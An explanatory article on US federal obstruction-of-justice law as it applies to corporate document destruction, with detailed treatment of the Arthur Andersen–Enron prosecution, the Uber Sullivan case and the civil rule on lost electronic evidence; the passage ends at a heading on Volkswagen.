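# Document destruction and obstruction charges in corporate concealment cases

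## When destroying records is a crime

Obstruction of justice is a group of crimes that involve interfering with an investigation or a legal proceeding, including by destroying records. In the United States, these crimes are mostly in one chapter of federal law, and they overlap considerably. The Congressional Research Service's *Obstruction of Justice* (2014), an overview for members of Congress, picks out six broad statutes from a much larger number. These six cover retaliating against witnesses and interfering with courts as well as destroying records.

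Regulators usually learn what a company knew about a defect or a dangerous product from the company's own test results, emails, chat messages and drafts. Without those records, the original wrong may be impossible to prove, and the deletion can be easier to prosecute. The same statutes apply to accounting firms, carmakers, oil companies and developers of artificial intelligence.

Whether deleting a document is a crime depends on the person's purpose and, under most of the statutes, on whether they had a particular proceeding in mind.

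### Routine deletion and the duty to preserve

A retention policy sets how long a company keeps each kind of record before deleting it. A firm might hold tax papers for seven years, ordinary email for two and chat messages for thirty days. Companies adopt these policies because storage costs money, some privacy laws forbid holding personal data longer than necessary, and lawyers may later have to read every message a company keeps. Companies also want to keep old files from future opponents, including the government. The Supreme Court accepted in its 2005 Arthur Andersen ruling that managers may ordinarily tell staff to follow such a policy.

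No general federal law requires a company to keep all its internal records, though narrower laws cover particular kinds. Section 1520 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2023) requires accountants who audit certain issuers of securities to keep their audit workpapers for five years, and a knowing and willful violation carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors using that section do not have to show that an investigation was under way. A company decides how long to keep most other records, such as internal safety tests, unless a specific rule applies.

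In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an employment discrimination suit in New York, Judge Shira Scheindlin wrote that a party that reasonably anticipates litigation must suspend its routine deletion and put a litigation hold in place. Many courts have since followed this formulation. A litigation hold is an instruction to stop deleting records relevant to an expected investigation or lawsuit. The company's lawyers work out who holds relevant material and write to those people, while the IT department switches off automatic deletion on their accounts. Holds often fail at the IT stage. For example, a chat application goes on erasing messages after thirty days because nobody changed the setting, or a technician wipes the laptop of an engineer who has left.

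Spoliation is the legal term for the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. It can result from carelessness and is not always a crime. Obstruction also requires a guilty state of mind. If a company ignores its deletion schedule for years, then starts enforcing it the week it hears of an investigation, the retention policy itself can become evidence of that state of mind.

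### The four main statutes

Four provisions of title 18 of the U.S. Code matter most when prosecutors consider charges over a company's records.

| Provision | Conduct | Mental state | Proceeding | Does it cover a person who acts alone? | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1505 | Obstructing a federal agency's proceeding or a congressional inquiry, or trying to | Corruptly | Must be pending | Yes | 5 years (8 if the offence involves terrorism) |
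| Section 1512(b) | Threatening, misleading or corruptly persuading another person, so that the other person destroys or withholds evidence | Knowingly, with intent to bring that result about | Official proceeding, pending or foreseen | No | 20 years |
| Section 1512(c)(1) | Altering, destroying, mutilating or concealing a record, document or other object | Corruptly, with intent to keep the evidence from use in the proceeding or to damage it | Official proceeding, pending or foreseen | Yes | 20 years |
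| Section 1519 | Altering, destroying, concealing or falsifying a record, document or tangible object | Knowingly, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal matter | None required; a contemplated matter is enough | Yes | 20 years |

Section 1505 is the oldest of the four and has the lowest maximum sentence. It applies only while an agency proceeding or congressional inquiry is under way, so it does not cover a company that shreds its files before either begins. Under a separate paragraph of the section, anyone who willfully destroys or withholds documents that the Justice Department has demanded under the Antitrust Civil Process Act, intending to avoid compliance, commits the same offence.

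Section 1512(b) requires a second person, so a manager can violate it by talking an assistant into emptying a filing cabinet but not by emptying the cabinet alone. That left a gap for people who shredded their own records before any proceeding had begun. Congress closed it in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the collapse of the energy company Enron and the shredding at its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The act added sections 1512(c) and 1519, both of which cover a person who destroys records alone. Someone who gets another person to destroy records can also be guilty under them, because federal law treats a person who willfully causes a crime as if that person had committed it. In 2008 Congress raised the maximum prison sentence under section 1512(b) from ten years to twenty, matching the two newer offences.

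Both parts of section 1512 require an official proceeding, which is a court case, a federal grand jury, a proceeding before Congress or a legally authorised proceeding before a federal agency. The Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Processes*, an archived part of its manual for prosecutors, notes that the proceeding may be civil or criminal. But the Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States* (2024) reports that a number of federal courts require more formality than a "mere investigation". An inspector's informal questions to an engineer might therefore not count, even though they clearly belong to an agency "matter" under section 1519. This difference between the two 2002 provisions is large in practice because corporate concealment often begins when a regulator is only asking questions.

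The other term is "corruptly", which Congress has defined for section 1505 as acting with an improper purpose, including by destroying or concealing a document. Congress did not define it for section 1512, where courts have variously defined it as consciousness of wrongdoing (the Supreme Court's phrase in the Andersen case), dishonesty with a specific intent to obstruct, or an intent to obtain an unlawful benefit. The Congressional Research Service notes that Justice Amy Coney Barrett called the meaning "unsettled" in 2024. The choice of definition will seldom matter when someone deliberately destroys evidence, but it could matter for an employee who deletes files because they believe a lawyer's advice that the retention policy requires it.

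### The nexus requirement

Intent to obstruct is hard to prove without showing what the person meant to obstruct. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *United States v. Aguilar* (1995). Robert Aguilar, a federal judge in California, had lied to FBI agents while a grand jury was investigating a related matter. Prosecutors charged him under section 1503, an older statute that protects the "due administration of justice" in the courts. The Court held that the lie did not violate the statute because it was uncertain whether the agents would testify before the grand jury. Prosecutors had not shown that the grand jury had summoned the agents or that they were acting on its behalf.

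This led to the nexus requirement, a link between the obstructive act and a particular proceeding the person had in mind. The court said that the act must have a relationship to the proceeding "in time, causation, or logic", and also that it must have the "natural and probable effect" of interfering with it. *Supreme Court's Bipolar Approach*, an article on the decision, traces the limit to the rule of lenity, the principle that courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The justices also worried about the breadth of the catch-all clause. *Obstruction of Justice Nexus Requirement* (2008), a law review article, quotes a passage in which they saw a need to "place metes and bounds" on it.

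Suppose an engineer deletes a folder of failed brake tests without knowing that a grand jury has begun to look into brake failures. The deletion harms the grand jury's work, but there is no nexus because the engineer had no proceeding in mind. If the engineer had read the subpoena first, the nexus would be clear. Cases are harder when people expect some kind of trouble but don't know what form it will take.

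Courts have extended the requirement beyond section 1503. The Supreme Court applied it to section 1512(b) in the Andersen case in 2005 and to a tax obstruction statute in *Marinello v. United States* (2018). Federal appeals courts have unanimously read it into section 1512(c)(2), the clause that follows the ban on destroying documents. The requirement is consistent with section 1512(f), under which a proceeding "need not be pending or about to be instituted", if the proceeding can lie in the future but the person must foresee a particular one. How much the person must know about the act's likely effect is less settled. *Knowledge and the Nexus Requirement in Obstruction-of-Justice Offenses*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, describes a split among the appeals courts and argues that prosecutors must still prove the defendant knew the act was likely to affect an official proceeding.

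### Destruction "in contemplation" of a federal matter

Congress drafted section 1519 to avoid most of this difficulty. A person violates it by destroying a record to hamper a federal agency's investigation or handling of any matter within the agency's authority. The section also covers destruction "in relation to or contemplation of any such matter". It does not mention an official proceeding or use the word "corruptly". The model jury instruction in the Ninth Circuit's *Obstruction of Justice*, which trial judges in the western states use as a template, refers to an "actual or contemplated investigation".

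*United States v. Gray* (2011) concerned guards at a privately run detention centre who had falsified reports. The federal appeals court in New York declined to read the nexus requirement into section 1519, holding that the government need not prove that a federal investigation existed or was even likely. On that reading, an executive who learns of a safety defect and deletes the test data to keep it from a regulator commits the crime at the moment of deletion, even if the regulator never asks for the data.

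The intent element limits the statute's breadth. Prosecutors must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that the executive deleted the data to impede a federal matter, and deletion on schedule under a retention policy gives them little evidence of that. The statute also covers deletion before any subpoena or investigation, but proof of motive is often weakest then because prosecutors depend on what people wrote or said about why they were deleting.

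### Fish and rioters

Two Supreme Court decisions, neither in a corporate case, have since narrowed the 2002 provisions. John Yates captained a fishing boat in the Gulf of Mexico. An officer found undersized grouper on board and told Yates to keep them for seizure, but Yates had the crew throw them into the sea. Prosecutors charged him under section 1519 with destroying a "tangible object". In 2015 the court reversed the conviction five to four. According to SCOTUSblog's *Yates v. United States* (2015), the court held that a tangible object in section 1519 is "one used to record or preserve information".

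Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for four justices, and Justice Samuel Alito supplied the fifth vote in a separate opinion, according to Willamette Law Online's *Yates v. United States* (2015). Ginsburg relied on the neighbouring words "record" and "document" and on the title of section 1519, which refers to records. She refused to treat the section as a general ban on destroying physical evidence, according to Justia's *Yates v. United States* (2015). Justice Elena Kagan dissented because she thought a fish was obviously a tangible object, though she called section 1519 a bad law because it was too broad and its penalties were too high.

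*Yates* changes little for companies, because hard drives, phones and servers all record information. A company that melts down a defective valve, which does not record information, to keep it from a court would more naturally face a charge under section 1512(c)(1), which covers any "record, document, or other object".

*Fischer v. United States* (2024) arose from the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Prosecutors had charged Joseph Fischer under section 1512(c)(2), which sets a penalty of up to twenty years in prison for anyone who corruptly "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes any official proceeding". The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the clause covers only conduct that impairs the availability or integrity of things used in the proceeding. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that "otherwise" must be read in light of the preceding ban on destroying documents,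 and that Congress had written the clause to fill a gap exposed by the Enron affair. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, read "otherwise" to mean "by other means" and would have kept the clause as the broad catch-all that its wording suggests.

Section 1512(c) still covers the main kinds of corporate concealment after the Supreme Court's *Fischer v. United States* (2024). The document clause, section 1512(c)(1), was never in dispute. The decision's headnotes give creating false evidence as an example of what the "otherwise" clause still covers, and they describe that clause as protecting witness testimony and "intangible information" as well as physical records. It would cover a company that fabricated a test report for an agency hearing.

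### Joseph Sullivan and obstruction without destruction

People can also obstruct an investigation by withholding information, even if they destroy no records. Joseph Sullivan, chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber from 2015 to 2017, was convicted under section 1505 for this kind of concealment. The facts of his case come from the Ninth Circuit's ruling in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), which upheld the conviction.

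In 2014 a hacker found an access key to Uber's cloud storage in publicly posted code and downloaded data on tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began investigating Uber's data security. Sullivan joined Uber the next year, gave a presentation to FTC staff and testified about the company's encryption. In October 2016 hackers got in in much the same way and took the unencrypted names and licence numbers of some 600,000 people.

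Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach. Sullivan and colleagues tracked down the hackers and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research under Uber's "bug bounty" programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, and they agreed to delete the stolen data. Sullivan kept approving statements to the FTC that the stored data was encrypted. A new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, arrived in the autumn of 2017, learned what had happened, fired Sullivan and made the breach public. The FTC then withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and prepared a stricter one.

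A jury convicted Sullivan of obstruction under section 1505 and of misprision, the crime of concealing someone else's felony. The trial judge imposed three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to Business Law Today's *Current Month (March 2025)* (2025).

Sullivan argued on appeal that the trial judge should have required the jury to find a nexus between the concealment and the FTC proceeding. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in March 2025 and amended its opinion in November. The trial judge had told jurors that a proceeding must be pending, that Sullivan must have known of it, and that he must have intentionally and corruptly tried to obstruct it. The appeals court held that these elements already implied a nexus because the case involved only one proceeding and Sullivan was plainly aware of it.

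Sullivan also argued that a person cannot obstruct an agency by silence without a personal duty to speak. The court did not decide the question because Uber admittedly had a duty to disclose, and any reasonable jury that found Sullivan hid the breach from the FTC would also have found that he caused Uber to break that duty. It therefore remains open in that court whether silence alone can violate section 1505 when neither the person nor the company has a duty to disclose. The question matters wherever a regulator can ask a company questions but the law does not require the company to volunteer the answers.

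Sullivan petitioned the Supreme Court in March 2026. MLex's *US DOJ opposes high court review of Uber security officer's conviction* (2026) reported that the Justice Department agreed that a nexus is required but opposed review, disputing that the case raised the issue. The Supreme Court docket for *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) lists the petition for the justices' conference of June 25, 2026.

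### How an employee's act becomes the company's crime

Prosecutors did not charge Uber itself. In a 2022 non-prosecution agreement, the company accepted responsibility for its employees' concealment of the breach. It had good reason to settle, because federal law makes it fairly easy to convict a corporation for what its employees do.

A company is guilty of an employee's crime if the employee acted within the scope of the job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. The rule dates from *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction over illegal rebates that its employees had paid. The employee need not be senior, and the company can be guilty even if its policy forbade the conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld a conviction although the purchasing agent had acted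 against instructions. An engineer who deletes a project folder to spare the employer a recall can therefore make the employer guilty of a felony, even if the legal department had already issued a litigation hold. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to obstruction in 2017 over deletions by its employees.

The company has a defence if the employee acted purely for personal reasons, such as hiding an affair or a private fraud against the firm. The defence fails if the employee also meant to benefit the company. The law is less settled when no single employee had the necessary intent. Some courts have let prosecutors add together what different employees knew, but they have been much more reluctant to find a corrupt purpose by combining the states of mind of employees who were each innocent. A company has probably not committed obstruction if its software deletes evidence while each department assumes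 that another has stopped the deletion.

A corporation cannot go to prison, so the twenty-year maximums apply only to individuals. The general maximum fine for an organisation is $500,000 per felony, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is greater. A conviction can cost a large company more than the fine, because the company may lose licences or government contracts.

### The civil rule on lost electronic evidence

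Most disputes over missing corporate records never reach a criminal court. In federal civil cases, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), in its present form since December 2015, governs the loss of electronic records. It applies when a party should have preserved electronic information because litigation was under way or expected, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it from another source. The rule does not apply if copies of a deleted email survive in the recipient's account.

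The judge's options then depend on harm and intent. If the loss has prejudiced the other side, even through carelessness, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as making the party that lost the evidence pay the opponent's costs or allowing evidence about the loss at trial. Severe sanctions require a finding that the party acted "with the intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation". With that finding, the judge may dismiss the case, enter judgment against that party, or draw an adverse inference, which means assuming, or telling the jury that it may or must assume, that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it.

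The drafters chose this threshold deliberately. Some courts, including the federal appeals court in New York, had allowed adverse inferences for mere negligence, and companies complained that fear of such rulings made them keep everything. Under the 2015 rule, a company can escape the inference if it forgot to switch off automatic deletion, but not if it left deletion running to get rid of the messages. Judges usually have to infer intent from circumstances such as when the company knew of the dispute, who could have changed the setting, and whether anyone was told to move a conversation to a channel that kept no history. Many courts require only that intent be more likely than not, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a company can lose a lawsuit over a deletion that would not support a criminal charge.

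## Arthur Andersen and the Enron files

Arthur Andersen was one of the "Big Five" accounting firms when its largest client, the energy company Enron, collapsed in late 2001. For several weeks that autumn, Andersen staff shredded and deleted Enron records while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, was starting to look into Enron's accounts. A Houston jury convicted the firm of obstruction in June 2002. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had almost ceased to exist.

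### From the first warnings to the subpoena

Andersen audited Enron's published accounts and also sold it internal auditing and consulting, for $58 million in 2000 alone. More than 100 people worked on the account under David Duncan, a partner in Houston. In the federal appeals court's opinion, *United States of America versus Arthur Andersen, LLP*, Judge Patrick Higginbotham (2004) described how Enron hid losses at some of its off-the-books entities behind profits at others. Andersen's accounting experts had told Duncan that this was a "black and white" violation of accounting rules.

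In June 2001 Andersen paid a $7 million SEC fine over its audits of the rubbish company Waste Management and accepted an injunction against further violations of securities law. That summer the SEC was suing an Andersen partner for fraud over the audit of Sunbeam, an appliance maker. So when Enron's chief executive resigned in August and its share price kept falling, senior people at Andersen knew what an SEC investigation would involve. They formed a crisis group in September, and Nancy Temple, an in-house lawyer in Chicago, was taking part by the end of the month.

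The table is based on Higginbotham's opinion and the fuller account by Clement, Wray and Collery in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, which the government filed in December 2004 to persuade the Supreme Court not to take the case. The brief presents the prosecution's side, but Andersen never denied that its staff had shredded documents on a large scale.

| Date in 2001 | What the firm knew about the inquiry | What its people did about records |
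|---|---|---|
| 9–10 October | Temple writes in her notes that an SEC investigation is "highly probable" | Michael Odom, a Houston partner, urges staff to comply with the retention policy |
| 12 October | Temple logs Enron in the firm's legal tracking system as a "government regulatory investigation" | Minutes later she suggests that Odom remind the Enron team of the policy, and Odom forwards her email to Duncan |
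| 16 October | Enron announces a $1.01 billion charge and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholder equity | Temple suggests edits to a memorandum by Duncan |
| 19 October | Andersen receives a copy of the SEC's letter asking Enron for information | Temple emails a link to the policy to one of the firm's accounting experts, and that group deletes hundreds of Enron emails |
| 20 October | The crisis group discusses the SEC inquiry | Temple twice tells the group to follow the policy |
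| 23 October | Enron's chairman cites the SEC inquiry in declining to answer analysts' questions | Duncan orders the whole team to comply, at an "urgent" and "mandatory" meeting |
| 30 October | Two senior SEC enforcement officials sign a second letter to Enron | Shredding continues |
| 8–9 November | The SEC serves a subpoena on Andersen | Duncan's assistant tells the team to stop shredding |

Andersen's policy was to keep only what supported the final audit opinion and destroy everything else, including drafts and notes. Duncan's team had mostly ignored this policy. It also forbade destroying related information "in cases of threatened litigation", and according to Clement and colleagues it listed SEC investigations among the situations in which nobody could alter or delete files. Anyone following the whole policy would have stopped deleting Enron material by 12 October, when Temple classified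 the matter as a government investigation.

In remarks on 10 October, which the jury saw on video, Odom explained frankly why a company might want such a policy. He said that if staff destroyed something in the normal course and a lawsuit was filed the next day, "that's great", because whatever might have interested somebody was "gone and irretrievable". Andersen maintained that he was not talking about Enron.

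The day after Duncan's meeting, an employee emailed colleagues about getting the team into compliance, working overtime if necessary, according to CNN/Money's *Another Andersen memo found* (2002). The Houston team sent almost two tons of paper to the firm's main office there for shredding. Prosecutors showed the jury a chart in which the quantity stayed below 500 pounds for most of the year, then jumped to nearly 2,500 pounds on 25 October. Staff also deleted tens of thousands of emails and other electronic files, at least three times the usual rate by the government's count. Kathleen Brickey's law review article on the firm's defence, *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (2003), reports that partners in Chicago and London also took an email from the legal department as a signal and began deleting files and shredding records.

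Some people at the firm objected. On 26 October a partner named John Riley heard the shredders in Houston and told Duncan that this "wouldn't be the best time in the world" to use them. About a week later another partner, David Stulb, saw Duncan about to throw away a document that Duncan called "another smoking gun", told him to keep it, and warned Temple that Duncan needed guidance. Clement and colleagues write that Temple promised to deal with it and did nothing. In Portland, Oregon, a supervisor refused to let the local team clean up its files. None of this had come out by January 2002, when Representative James Greenwood opened the hearing printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel* (2002). Greenwood said investigators had not yet found a single employee who had raised concerns.

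Andersen's lawyers explained the destruction at trial by saying that Duncan's team had fallen behind on its filing and that Duncan did not want the superiors he expected from Chicago to see the mess. They pointed to 1,660 boxes of desk files and multiple copies of important documents that had survived. Temple had told congressional investigators that she only wanted to make sure the team recorded its key conclusions properly. Greenwood did not doubt her intentions, but he noted that the policy also required staff to destroy everything else, and that recipients could reasonably read her reminders as instructions to do so.

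### The charge and what the jury heard about intent

Andersen reported the destruction to the SEC and the Justice Department in early January 2002 and then fired Duncan. In March, prosecutors charged the firm with one count under section 1512(b), alleging that it had corruptly persuaded its own people to destroy or withhold documents. Duncan pleaded guilty to obstruction in April and testified for the government.

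The choice of statute looks odd, since the obvious wrong was the shredding. *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, John Hasnas's article in the Cato Institute's review of Supreme Court decisions, attributes this to a gap in the law that Congress closed only in 2002, which left prosecutors to pursue the people who had urged others to shred. Clement and colleagues argued for the government that most of the shredding was itself a crime under section 1505, because it took place after Andersen knew of the SEC's informal inquiry. But section 1505 requires a pending proceeding, and Andersen disputed that an informal inquiry was an official proceeding. Section 1512(b) also covers future proceedings, so prosecutors could rely on the formal investigation that everyone at the firm could see coming.

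The charge also made the persuader's state of mind central to the trial. Judge Melinda Harmon told jurors that a person acted "corruptly" by having an improper purpose, which here meant intending to "subvert, undermine, or impede" the SEC's fact-finding. Andersen had asked for the first two verbs, and Harmon added "impede" at the government's request, over the firm's objection. She told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed that its conduct was lawful", and even if the SEC's proceeding had not yet begun. She declined to tell them that the firm must have had a particular proceeding in mind.

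After seven days the jurors reported that they were deadlocked. Harmon gave them an Allen charge, an instruction that urges a divided jury to try again, and they convicted Andersen three days later, on 15 June 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005). The firm received five years' probation and a $500,000 fine.

### The Temple memorandum

*Statement of Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson on the Arthur Andersen Verdict* (2002) presented the conviction as a judgment on the destruction of tons of paper and many electronic files, but jurors gave reporters a different account.

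Jurors said the verdict rested on an email of 16 October about a memorandum. Enron had described its $1.01 billion charge as "non-recurring", or one-off, and kept the phrase after Andersen advised that it was misleading. Duncan recorded the disagreement in a draft internal memorandum, which he sent to Temple, among others. The Los Angeles Times' *'I Recommend ... Deleting My Name'* (2002) printed the email she sent in reply. She recommended removing her name and any mention of the legal group, partly to protect attorney-client privilege and partly because being named made it more likely that she would have to testify, "which I prefer to avoid". She also suggested deleting "some language that might suggest we have concluded the release is misleading". An investigator who later read the edited memorandum would have had less reason to think that Enron's auditors had caught their client misleading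 investors.

Mark Babineck (2002) reported for the Associated Press on how the jury reached its verdict. Juror Jack Gallo said they had listed five people who might have been the corrupt persuader and crossed out names until one remained. They crossed out Duncan, who had ordered the clean-up and already pleaded guilty. The foreman, Oscar Criner, called the evidence about shredding and deletion "largely superficial and largely circumstantial". *Brief of Amicus Curiae National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers* (Dratel, Weiner and colleagues, 2005) collected more juror interviews from newspapers. Criner had told one newspaper that the finding "almost had nothing to do with shredding documents", and juror Wanda McKay had told another, "One person did one thing and tore the whole company down."

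Some of the twelve jurors gave these recollections to reporters after the verdict, and the lawyers who collected them wanted the conviction overturned. Still, several news organisations reported the same account at the time, and it fits the evidence. The shredding had an innocent explanation, though a strained one, and the man who ordered it had spent days on the witness stand denying any overt effort to destroy Enron documents. Temple had given her reasons in an email that survived.

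Tech Monitor reported that Andersen's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial because the indictment was about shredding and deletion. They got neither, and the firm appealed.

### The Supreme Court's reversal

The appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2004. Higginbotham reasoned that a company may follow a retention policy when no investigation threatens, but that suddenly enforcing "a lazy document retention policy" when an investigation is imminent is easier to see as improper. He conceded that Andersen's argument about a particular proceeding was "not without force", but rejected it because both sides had tried the case on the understanding that the SEC was the opponent Andersen feared. The jury therefore could not have convicted the firm merely for having a policy, he concluded.

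On 31 May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's short opinion came less than five weeks after oral argument, according to SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*.

Rehnquist thought that persuading someone to keep information from the government was often harmless. A mother may urge her son to invoke his right to silence, and a lawyer may advise a client to withhold privileged papers. A manager may likewise tell staff to follow a valid retention policy, even if the company adopted it partly to keep documents out of official hands. He therefore read "corruptly" as the word that separates criminal persuasion from innocent persuasion, because the statute would otherwise cover a great deal of ordinary conduct.

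The statute punishes anyone who "knowingly ... corruptly persuades" another person. The government argued that "knowingly" did not apply to "corruptly persuades", so prosecutors would not have to show that the persuader knew the persuasion was corrupt. The justices rejected this argument and read the words together in their ordinary sense. "Knowingly" implies awareness, and "corruptly" implies something wrongful, immoral or depraved. As Hasnas summarises the holding, only a person conscious of wrongdoing can knowingly and corruptly persuade.

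Harmon's instructions allowed the jury to convict even if the firm sincerely believed it was acting lawfully, and the justices found it "striking how little culpability the instructions required". The instructions also included "impede" in the definition of "corruptly". A person can impede an investigation innocently, so "corruptly" no longer excluded innocent conduct.

Harmon's instructions also let the jury convict without finding a nexus between the persuasion to destroy documents and a particular proceeding. The statute did not require a pending proceeding, but the justices held that a defendant who persuaded others to destroy documents must have had in mind a particular proceeding in which those documents might matter. They based this requirement on *Aguilar*, the 1995 case about the judge who lied to the FBI.

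The Supreme Court held that the jury had received the wrong instructions, but it did not find Andersen innocent. As the law firm Perkins Coie (2005) pointed out to clients, the Court avoided evaluating Andersen's conduct directly. A properly instructed jury might have convicted on evidence in the record, such as Temple's note that an SEC investigation was "highly probable" and Duncan's knowledge of the SEC's letter when he called his meeting. No jury ever considered that evidence under correct instructions. In *United States v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2005), the Fifth Circuit returned the case to Houston in December 2005 so that the government could move to dismiss the indictment. Duncan later withdrew his guilty plea.

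The ruling was more help to Frank Quattrone, an investment banker. In December 2000, while his bank was under investigation over share offerings, Quattrone forwarded an email encouraging staff to "catch up on file cleaning" and added his own advice to do so. A jury convicted him under section 1512(b) and two other obstruction statutes. Hasnas thought the jury instructions at Quattrone's trial were even worse than those at Andersen's, because the judge told jurors outright that they need not find a nexus. An appeals court threw out the convictions in 2006 because of the instructions.

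### The same conduct under the 2002 statutes

Congress had changed the law by the time the justices ruled. Clement and colleagues had told them that most prosecutors would in future charge document destruction under section 1519, which does not require corrupt persuasion, so the meaning of section 1512(b) no longer mattered much. Hasnas, who welcomed the ruling, agreed that the ruling had little practical effect and called section 1512(b) a "dead letter".

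Duncan's order of 23 October would be the easiest act to charge today. The SEC had already written to Enron by then, and under section 1519 prosecutors would not have to show that the informal inquiry was an official proceeding or that one person had persuaded another to destroy documents. They would have to prove that Duncan meant to hamper the SEC. According to the government's brief, Duncan gave the order out of concern that "extraneous material" in the files could be used against the firm in civil suits and in the SEC's investigation. A jury that believed this could convict Duncan and, based on his conduct, the firm.

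But the real jury heard much of that evidence, under instructions that set a lower standard of culpability than the law required, and several jurors still said the shredding did not persuade them. Although the new statutes remove legal obstacles, jurors who accepted the innocent explanation that Duncan was tidying up for a visit from Chicago would still have to acquit under section 1519.

Section 1512(c)(1) fits less clearly because it still requires an official proceeding and still uses the word "corruptly". Hasnas argues that the Andersen holding does not apply to that clause because it omits "knowingly". Courts that read "corruptly" as consciousness of wrongdoing would still face the same question.

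Temple's email would be harder to prosecute than the shredding, even though it was the basis for the firm's conviction. Section 1519 covers altering or falsifying a record to influence a federal matter, and a memorandum is a record. However, Temple was a lawyer commenting on a draft, and lawyers normally ask for changes to protect privilege. Another section of the obstruction chapter exempts "lawful, bona fide, legal representation". Dratel and colleagues argued that lawyers make such edits every day and that the Andersen conviction had left the exemption without effect. Still, the request to delete the word "misleading" is difficult to explain as protecting privilege. Whether it was a crime would depend on whether Temple wanted an accurate memorandum or one that would mislead the SEC.

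### The end of the firm

Andersen's US workforce shrank from about 28,000 partners and employees to fewer than 3,000 after it closed its public auditing practice at the end of August 2002, according to Brickey. Most of the decline came before the verdict. The Christian Science Monitor's *Andersen's guilty verdict puts chill on other boardrooms* put the workforce at 26,000 in March, the month of the indictment, and 10,000 in mid-June. On the day of the verdict, the SEC (2002) announced that Andersen would stop practising before it by 31 August. By the time of the Supreme Court's ruling, about 200 people remained, mostly to process claims against the firm.

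A criminal charge is unusually dangerous for an audit firm. Under SEC rules, a felony conviction would bar Andersen from auditing public companies unless the SEC granted a waiver, which it would not promise. Clients that needed their accounts signed the following spring could not wait for the trial to find out whether Andersen would still be in business. Andersen's lawyers therefore told the Justice Department that an indictment would be a death sentence for a firm most of whose staff had never handled an Enron file.

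Andersen had tried to avoid the indictment with a deferred prosecution agreement, a settlement in which prosecutors drop the charges if the company meets set terms. It offered sweeping reforms, an outside monitor and discipline for those responsible. The talks failed mainly because prosecutors insisted that Andersen itself admit wrongdoing. The firm also feared losing its state licences, and its partners struggled to agree on a decision in time. In April, a month after the charge became public, Andersen offered to admit wrongdoing by some employees, but the Justice Department refused.

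Brickey thinks the government was right to prosecute. Andersen had already entered a deferred prosecution agreement in 1996 over its work for Colonial Realty, a Connecticut property company. In that case too, staff had destroyed "extraneous" files once the client's troubles began to surface. A partner whom the SEC had suspended over Waste Management wrote the firm's retention policy. Neither episode had changed the firm much. Brickey also answers the complaint that prosecutors should have left the rest of the firm alone. The Houston office was not a separate legal entity, so the only organisation they could charge was the whole partnership.

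### The argument over indicting companies

Critics of the prosecution hold that the government destroyed a large firm over a charge that did not stand up. A Cato Institute commentary called the result a "corporate death sentence" and accused prosecutors of trying to remove the requirement of a guilty state of mind from the offence. *Arthur Andersen and the capital punishment debate*, which applies arguments about executing people to the firm's closure, instead finds the penalty justified.

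The indictment probably made Andersen's collapse faster and more certain, but nobody can say whether the firm would have survived without it. Both sides tend to assume that the indictment caused the collapse, and the timing supports them, since the firm lost some 16,000 people between the month of the charge and the verdict. Even without the charge, though, clients had reasons to leave the firm that had audited Enron, one of the largest corporate failures in American history. Andersen also faced investor lawsuits that could have ruined it on their own. Two rivals, Deloitte and Ernst & Young, had ended merger talks over those liabilities by the time the indictment became public, according to a press report that Brickey cites.

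Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* describes how defence lawyers repeated the story for years as a lesson that the government should rarely charge a company. It credits the story with moving prosecutors towards deferred and non-prosecution agreements. The change was visible within the Enron investigation, where the bank Merrill Lynch avoided charges in 2003 by accepting responsibility for crimes its employees may have committed. Andersen's trial lawyer, Rusty Hardin, said the firm would have taken such a deal "in a New York second". Brickey found this curious, since Andersen had refused to accept responsibility as a firm when it had the chance.

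*Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an empirical study in the *Texas Law Review*, found in later data that over about a decade companies became less likely to be prosecuted and individuals less likely to face criminal liability, while fines on companies grew. This is consistent with the account that the Andersen case frightened prosecutors, but the same pattern would also appear if they had come to prefer settlements for other reasons, such as the cost of trials.

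In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Gabriel Markoff (2012) tested the fear that a conviction destroys a company. He looked at publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. He concluded that the Justice Department should prosecute more companies and keep deferred prosecution agreements for extraordinary cases, especially since a conviction can also come with a compliance programme.

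The finding is good evidence against the general claim that a conviction puts a company out of business, but weaker evidence about firms like Andersen, which was a partnership and so would not have been in the sample. Prosecutors also choose whom to charge, and if they settled with the companies most likely to collapse, the companies they convicted would be those more likely to survive. A carmaker or an oil company can keep selling its products after a guilty plea, but an auditor that loses the right to practise before the SEC can no longer audit public companies.

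## Volkswagen: deletion before the litigation hold

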